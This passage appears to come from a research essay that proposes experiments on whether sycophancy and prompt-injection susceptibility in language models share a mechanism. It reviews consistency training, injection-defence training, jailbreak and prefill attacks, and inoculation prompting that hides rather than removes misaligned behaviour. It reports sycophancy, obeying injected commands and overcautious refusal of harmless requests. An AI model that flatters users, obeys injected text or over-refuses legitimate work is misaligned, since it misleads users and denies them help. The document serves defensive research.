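The table gives the main possible results of the pruning test, using invented rates. Except where noted, the results are for removing weights selected using sycophantic answers, and random pruning has no effect. Every fall in a rate is about 0.8 in log-odds. Detecting the fall from 90% to 80% in obedience to the user's commands would take about 200 commands per version of the model.

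The result in the second row would be the most interesting, but it would not by itself support approval-seeking as the explanation. The existing pruned models also respond less to credible sources, so the shared weights could belong to a general mechanism for acting on text in the prompt. To show that approval-seeking is the better explanation, researchers would need to find weights whose removal reduces both behaviours without stopping the model from accepting a good correction from a textbook.

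| Outcome | Flip rate | Attack success | User's commands obeyed | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 57% | 40% | 90% | | |
| Both behaviours fall | 37% | 23% | 90% | The removed weights support both | Does the model still accept claims from credible sources? |
| Only sycophancy falls | 37% | 40% | 90% | These weights do not support injection | Repeat without protecting general instructions |
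| Only injection falls, after removing weights selected from obeyed injections | 57% | 23% | 90% | Injection has some weights of its own | Try unfamiliar attacks and other kinds of user pressure |
| Both fall, and so does ordinary obedience | 37% | 23% | 80% | The removed weights support following instructions in general | Look for a smaller set that spares the user's commands |
| Neither falls | 57% | 40% | 90% | The selection missed the important weights, or the model has backups; no evidence about a link | Remove more weights, or score them in groups |

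## Training against one behaviour and measuring the other

Retraining can test for a shared mechanism even if nobody knows which components to disable. Researchers would train a model only against sycophancy and compare its attack success rate before and after. They would then train the original model only against injection and compare its flip rates before and after. If training against one behaviour also reduces the other, and the model hasn't got worse at everything, the training has probably changed something that both depend on.

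Nobody seems to have published either half of this test. The nearest results are from methods that reduce several bad behaviours when researchers train on each one separately. This is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than transfer from one behaviour to the other would be, because the same method can work on problems with different causes.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that a model often responds well to a plain prompt but badly once an irrelevant cue is added. In sycophancy the cue is the user's opinion, and in a jailbreak it is text, such as a role-play scenario, that the user wraps around a request the model would normally refuse. Consistency training teaches the model to respond as if the cue weren't there.

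In the output version, the researchers ask the model for the capital of Australia and save its answer, "Canberra". They then train the model to give that answer when the user adds the cue "I think it's Sydney". Because the model supplies its own target, the method needs no answer key, but it also can't correct answers that the model gets wrong without the cue.

The activation version ignores the answer and trains the model's internal state. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ for the prompt with the cue, and $h^0_{t,l}$ the original model's activations for the plain prompt. Training minimises the average of

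$$\lVert h_{t,l} - h^0_{t,l} \rVert^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that the two prompts have in common.

The table gives percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each trained row combines two separate models, one trained against sycophancy and the other against jailbreaks.

| Training | User's wrong answer chosen | Accuracy without a suggestion | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
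|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Output version | 10.8 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation version | 13.3 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |

The output version nearly eliminated these jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests written to look harmful. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller, partly because Gemini rarely chose the user's wrong answer to begin with. In Gemma 3 27B, the output version lowered the sycophancy rate from 32.2% to 20.5%.

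Irpan and colleagues did not report how the sycophancy-trained model handled jailbreaks, or how the jailbreak-trained model handled sycophancy, so their results don't show that training against one reduces the other. They also found that two remedies for sycophancy had different effects inside Gemma 3 4B. The activation version of the training brought the internal states for the two prompts closer together, as intended, while the output version pushed them further apart. Since remedies for a single behaviour can work in such different ways, finding one remedy that works on two behaviours is only weak evidence that they share a cause.

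The same methods also work on injection. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five reasoning models on pairs of prompts with and without an injected instruction. In three of the models, both versions of consistency training cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to nearly zero. So consistency training can reduce sycophancy, jailbreaks and injection, but only because researchers chose a different cue for the model to ignore each time, and it could presumably teach a model to ignore unrelated cues too.

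Some of the apparent resistance did not hold up against stronger attacks. After output training, only 4.4% of fixed attacks on one benchmark succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B. Shah and colleagues also trained an attacker against the defended model and gave it eight tries per prompt. It succeeded on 57.4% of prompts in a different benchmark.

### A jailbreak is not an injection

Jailbreaks are a poor substitute for injections, although both involve an attacker and a model that does what it shouldn't. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something that the model should refuse to give anyone. *Meta-SecAlign* rules jailbreaks out of scope because its defence assumes an honest user.

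The correct responses also differ, because a model should refuse a jailbreak but continue the user's task when it encounters an injection. Training a model to refuse more often would reduce successful jailbreaks, but it could have no effect on injection, or could make the model refuse to summarise any page that contains a command.

Transfer between sycophancy and jailbreaks would therefore be weak evidence about injection, especially since a tendency to please the user would easily explain both.

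### Results from training on one threat and testing on another

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* trained Gemma-3-27B on one problem at a time and tested each resulting model on four problems. It used the output version for jailbreaks and frustration, and a variant that matches activity in the model's feed-forward layers for sycophancy.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill |
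|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Lower is better in every column. The sycophancy column gives the model's shift towards the user's wrong answer as a fraction of the untrained model's shift, and the jailbreak column gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded. Frustration is a score out of 10 for how distressed the model sounds when users keep rejecting its answers. In a prefill attack, someone writes the first words of the model's reply so that the model seems to have already agreed, and the score is the resulting increase in compliance.

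Jailbreak training apparently cut sycophancy by more than half. The paper suggests that in some of these threats, confident but misleading text pushes the model towards the wrong directive, and that training can teach a steadier response. If so, sycophancy training might well make models less susceptible to prompt injection too.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Jailbreaks succeeded 49% of the time before jailbreak training and 51% after, so greater resistance to jailbreaks can't explain the fall in sycophancy. In the paper's results for individual models, training this model directly on sycophancy with the same output method left 66% of the shift, and it would be odd for jailbreak data to work better than sycophancy data.

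The sycophancy column may also mix ratios with unscaled shifts. The individual results give a shift of 0.267 before sycophancy training and 0.039 after, a ratio of 0.15, but the column lists 0.04, which looks like the shift itself. If the 0.42 were also an unscaled shift, it would be above the original 0.267, and jailbreak training would have made the model more sycophantic. That seems less likely, since the 0.94 in the same column would then be implausibly high, but someone should check the units before relying on the result.

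In the other direction, sycophancy training barely changed the jailbreak rate (49% to 47%). With 100 prompts, a two-point difference is well within the noise. The fall in prefill attacks was larger, but all three kinds of training produced one, including training against frustration. The table has no row for a model fine-tuned on unrelated data, so any fine-tuning might have had a similar effect.

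Transfer can also be harmful. Frustration training raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%, perhaps because it taught the model to stay calm and keep helping when it should have refused. The paper concludes that training transfers when two threats require the same correction and can backfire when they require opposite ones. Sycophancy and injection fit neither case neatly. Both require the model to ignore some of the text and carry on, but resisting sycophancy means giving the user's words less weight, while resisting an injection means adhering to them.

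*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) comes closer to a transfer test because it measures two behaviours in the same trained models. The researchers added or subtracted an internal feature during fine-tuning, then switched it off. Sycophancy changed substantially in both directions on 400 test prompts, but refusal of 296 harmful requests didn't change consistently with it. This agrees with other researchers' finding that applying a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning had small, inconsistent effects on refusal. Replacing the harmful requests with prompt injections would provide half of the missing test, by measuring whether training that changes sycophancy also changes susceptibility to injection.

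### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

The other half needs a model trained only against injection, and some already exist. *Meta-SecAlign* builds its training data from ordinary tasks. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the accompanying data contain the name of the dish, "Omelette", and a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response is the original model's response without the yoga question, and the rejected response is its answer to that question alone. Direct preference optimisation then makes the recipe more likely relative to the answer about yoga.

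The user's request and the data arrive under separate labels, so the model can learn that only the request counts as an instruction. About half of the injections come before the genuine data and half after. When the injections always came at the end, Llama-3.3-70B learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which in agent tasks was often the user's request. It resisted every attack in AgentDojo, the agent test, but completed only 15.5% of legitimate tasks. Varying the position raised task completion to 84.5%, and only 1.9% of attacks succeeded.

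Even the better model isn't secure against a determined attacker. Attacks optimised against it succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model. But the better model did learn to handle commands as text. When asked to paraphrase a command without carrying it out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

There seem to be no published sycophancy scores from before and after this training. The same is true of instruction-hierarchy training, a related approach that teaches a model to prioritise developer and user instructions over tool output.

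Researchers could easily fill this gap by running a sycophancy test on the 8B and 70B *Meta-SecAlign* models and the Llama models they started from, all of which are public. If the original 8B model changes 57% of its answers under pressure, as in the pruning experiment, detecting a fall to 52% with 80% power would take about 1,550 questions per model if the two models answer different questions, and fewer if they answer the same ones.

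Researchers could also vary the strength of the defence without any more training. *Meta-SecAlign* does this by scaling the small set of weights that the defence adds, which trades usefulness against security. If sycophancy and susceptibility to injection share a mechanism that this training weakens, the flip rate should fall along with the attack success rate as the strength rises. Measurements at several strengths would be more convincing than a single difference between two models, although they would still come from only one training run.

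I would guess that the flip rate hardly changes, but a sycophancy test on the defended model could mislead in either direction. *Meta-SecAlign* trains a model to distrust the part of the prompt labelled as data, whereas an opinion like "I think it's Sydney" normally appears in the user's message. The training also rewards doing what the user asked, which might make the user's opinion more influential. Researchers could place the same claim in the user's message in one condition and in the data in another. If the claim lost influence only in the data, the model would have learned a rule about labels, and the experiment would provide little evidence about a wish to please.

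A similar preference method can also make sycophancy worse. Irpan and colleagues trained models to prefer the answer they had given without the user's suggestion over the one they had given with it. This worked well on the small Gemma 2 2B, but it raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the user's wrong answer from 14.0% to 27.0%.

### When less agreement isn't less sycophancy

A model can stop agreeing with a wrong user without correcting them, for example by refusing to answer or producing nonsense. This is a serious problem for a transfer test, because a model that does either will usually fail to carry out an injected command too.

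The best illustration is inoculation prompting, in which researchers fine-tune a model on data that display a bad behaviour and add an instruction to behave that way, such as telling the model to assume the user is right. They hope the model will learn to agree only when instructed to, not by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tried this with Gemma 2B on greatest-common-divisor problems. The user's proposed solution was always correct in the training data, so the model could learn simply to agree. Most of the training prompts asserting that the user was right reduced the model's later agreement with wrong solutions.

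*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (ICML 2026) rebuilt this test to prevent shortcuts and looked at what the models did instead of agreeing. With the inoculation prompt placed after the user's message, agreement fell by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by 55.3 points for the most effective prompt. But the models rejected the user's answer and gave the right one in under 0.6% of replies in every condition. Almost all of the average drop in agreement came from refusals, unusable answers, and replies that appeared to disagree but kept the user's wrong answer or reasoning.

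Training may also only hide an unwanted behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* used inoculation while fine-tuning three models on harmful advice about extreme sports. The models gave almost no misaligned answers under normal conditions, but restoring the training prompt brought the rate back to between 29% and 40%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that other prompts can also bring back a suppressed behaviour, and are better at it when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one during inoculated training. If anti-sycophancy training only hides sycophancy in this way, an unchanged attack success rate would be weak evidence about whether the two behaviours share a mechanism.

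A third possibility is that training makes the model more certain of its answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that post-training changes how certain a model is of an answer much more than it changes how far a claim moves the model. Greater certainty would lower the flip rate without making injections less effective, which is another reason to record shifts in log-odds as well as flips.

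### Controls for a transfer test

Fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's behaviour, so the model trained against sycophancy should be compared with one that had the same amount of training on something unrelated. Researchers could train the second model on consistency pairs in which the cue is a change of formatting, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. The effect of anti-sycophancy training on injection is then the difference between the two models' susceptibility to it.

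A second comparison could test whether approval contributes to the effect by training the model on a cue that points to a wrong answer without any person endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B". Suppose 40% of attacks succeed after the formatting training and 25% after the sycophancy training. If training on the impersonal cue also gives 25%, the model has probably learned to ignore distracting text in general. If it gives 39%, the effect depends on someone expressing an opinion, which is much closer to what the approval-seeking hypothesis predicts.

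Anti-sycophancy training can damage a model's general ability to follow instructions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary output method with one that trains on answers the model writes as it learns. Across three models, the newer method cut the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary method. The ordinary method also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores on tests of science, maths and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while the newer method kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

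A model damaged that badly would probably obey fewer injected commands too. Jailbreak training with the ordinary method did even more damage, leaving the same model with single-digit scores on all three tests. Even a low attack success rate from such a model would be meaningless. Han and colleagues tested each trained model on IFEval, which uses instructions with checkable requirements, and a transfer study should do the same. It should also give the model the injected commands as genuine user requests, because IFEval could miss a change that affects only that kind of command.

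A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a flip test. SycEval, which Yang and colleagues used to compare training stages, also measures how often a model moves from a wrong answer to a right one under pressure. SycEval calls this "progressive sycophancy", but in a transfer test it is mostly useful as a control, to check that the model still accepts warranted corrections. If training lowers this rate as much as the rate of right-to-wrong changes, the model has become stubborn.

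The evaluation needs a similar check of whether the model still praises users who deserve it. *FIGS* (2026) tested system prompts rather than training, and measured failures to validate deserving users separately from sycophancy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a prompt designed to avoid both problems cut sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9% without increasing those failures. Switching from this prompt to a purely factual one lowered sycophancy by another 17.5 points but raised the failures by 40.9 points. The trade-off is therefore at least partly avoidable.

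**Usable answers.** The study should set a minimum share of readable answers before anyone looks at the results. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) required 90%. That threshold excluded an early version of a small model that had a low sycophancy score but gave readable answers to only 37 of 100 questions. Injection tests need a similar minimum, such as one for the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.

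The experiment needs several runs of each kind of training, with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models. Suppose the attack success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With four runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.8 points and must exceed about 6.9 points to be statistically significant. With eight runs of each kind, about 4.3 points is enough. Testing a single pair of models on thousands more attacks would measure those two models more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much results vary between runs.

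### How far should transfer reach?

Researchers should first check whether training against one form of a behaviour also reduces its other forms. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a version of consistency training that matches the model's attention patterns removed about 98% of the shift towards a user's wrong answer, averaged over five models. On a separate test of agreement with users' opinions, where 50% means no sycophancy, the rate fell only from 90% to 84%. If training against one form of sycophancy barely affects another, its failure to reduce susceptibility to prompt injection would be weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

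The training may also have failed to reduce sycophancy itself. The output version left Qwen3-8B slightly more sycophantic than before on the held-out questions. A null result on injection means little unless the training clearly reduced sycophancy under kinds of pressure that weren't in the training data. For the same reason, the reverse test needs attacks that weren't in its training data.

Training against sycophancy and training against injection can give different results. Suppose a model obeys an injection because it first mistakes the text for the user's and then tries to please the user. Training against sycophancy would weaken the second step and so reduce both behaviours. Training against injection might only teach the model to tell the user's text from other text, which would leave sycophancy unchanged. A study that ran only the injection training would then find no link, even though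 the two behaviours share a mechanism.
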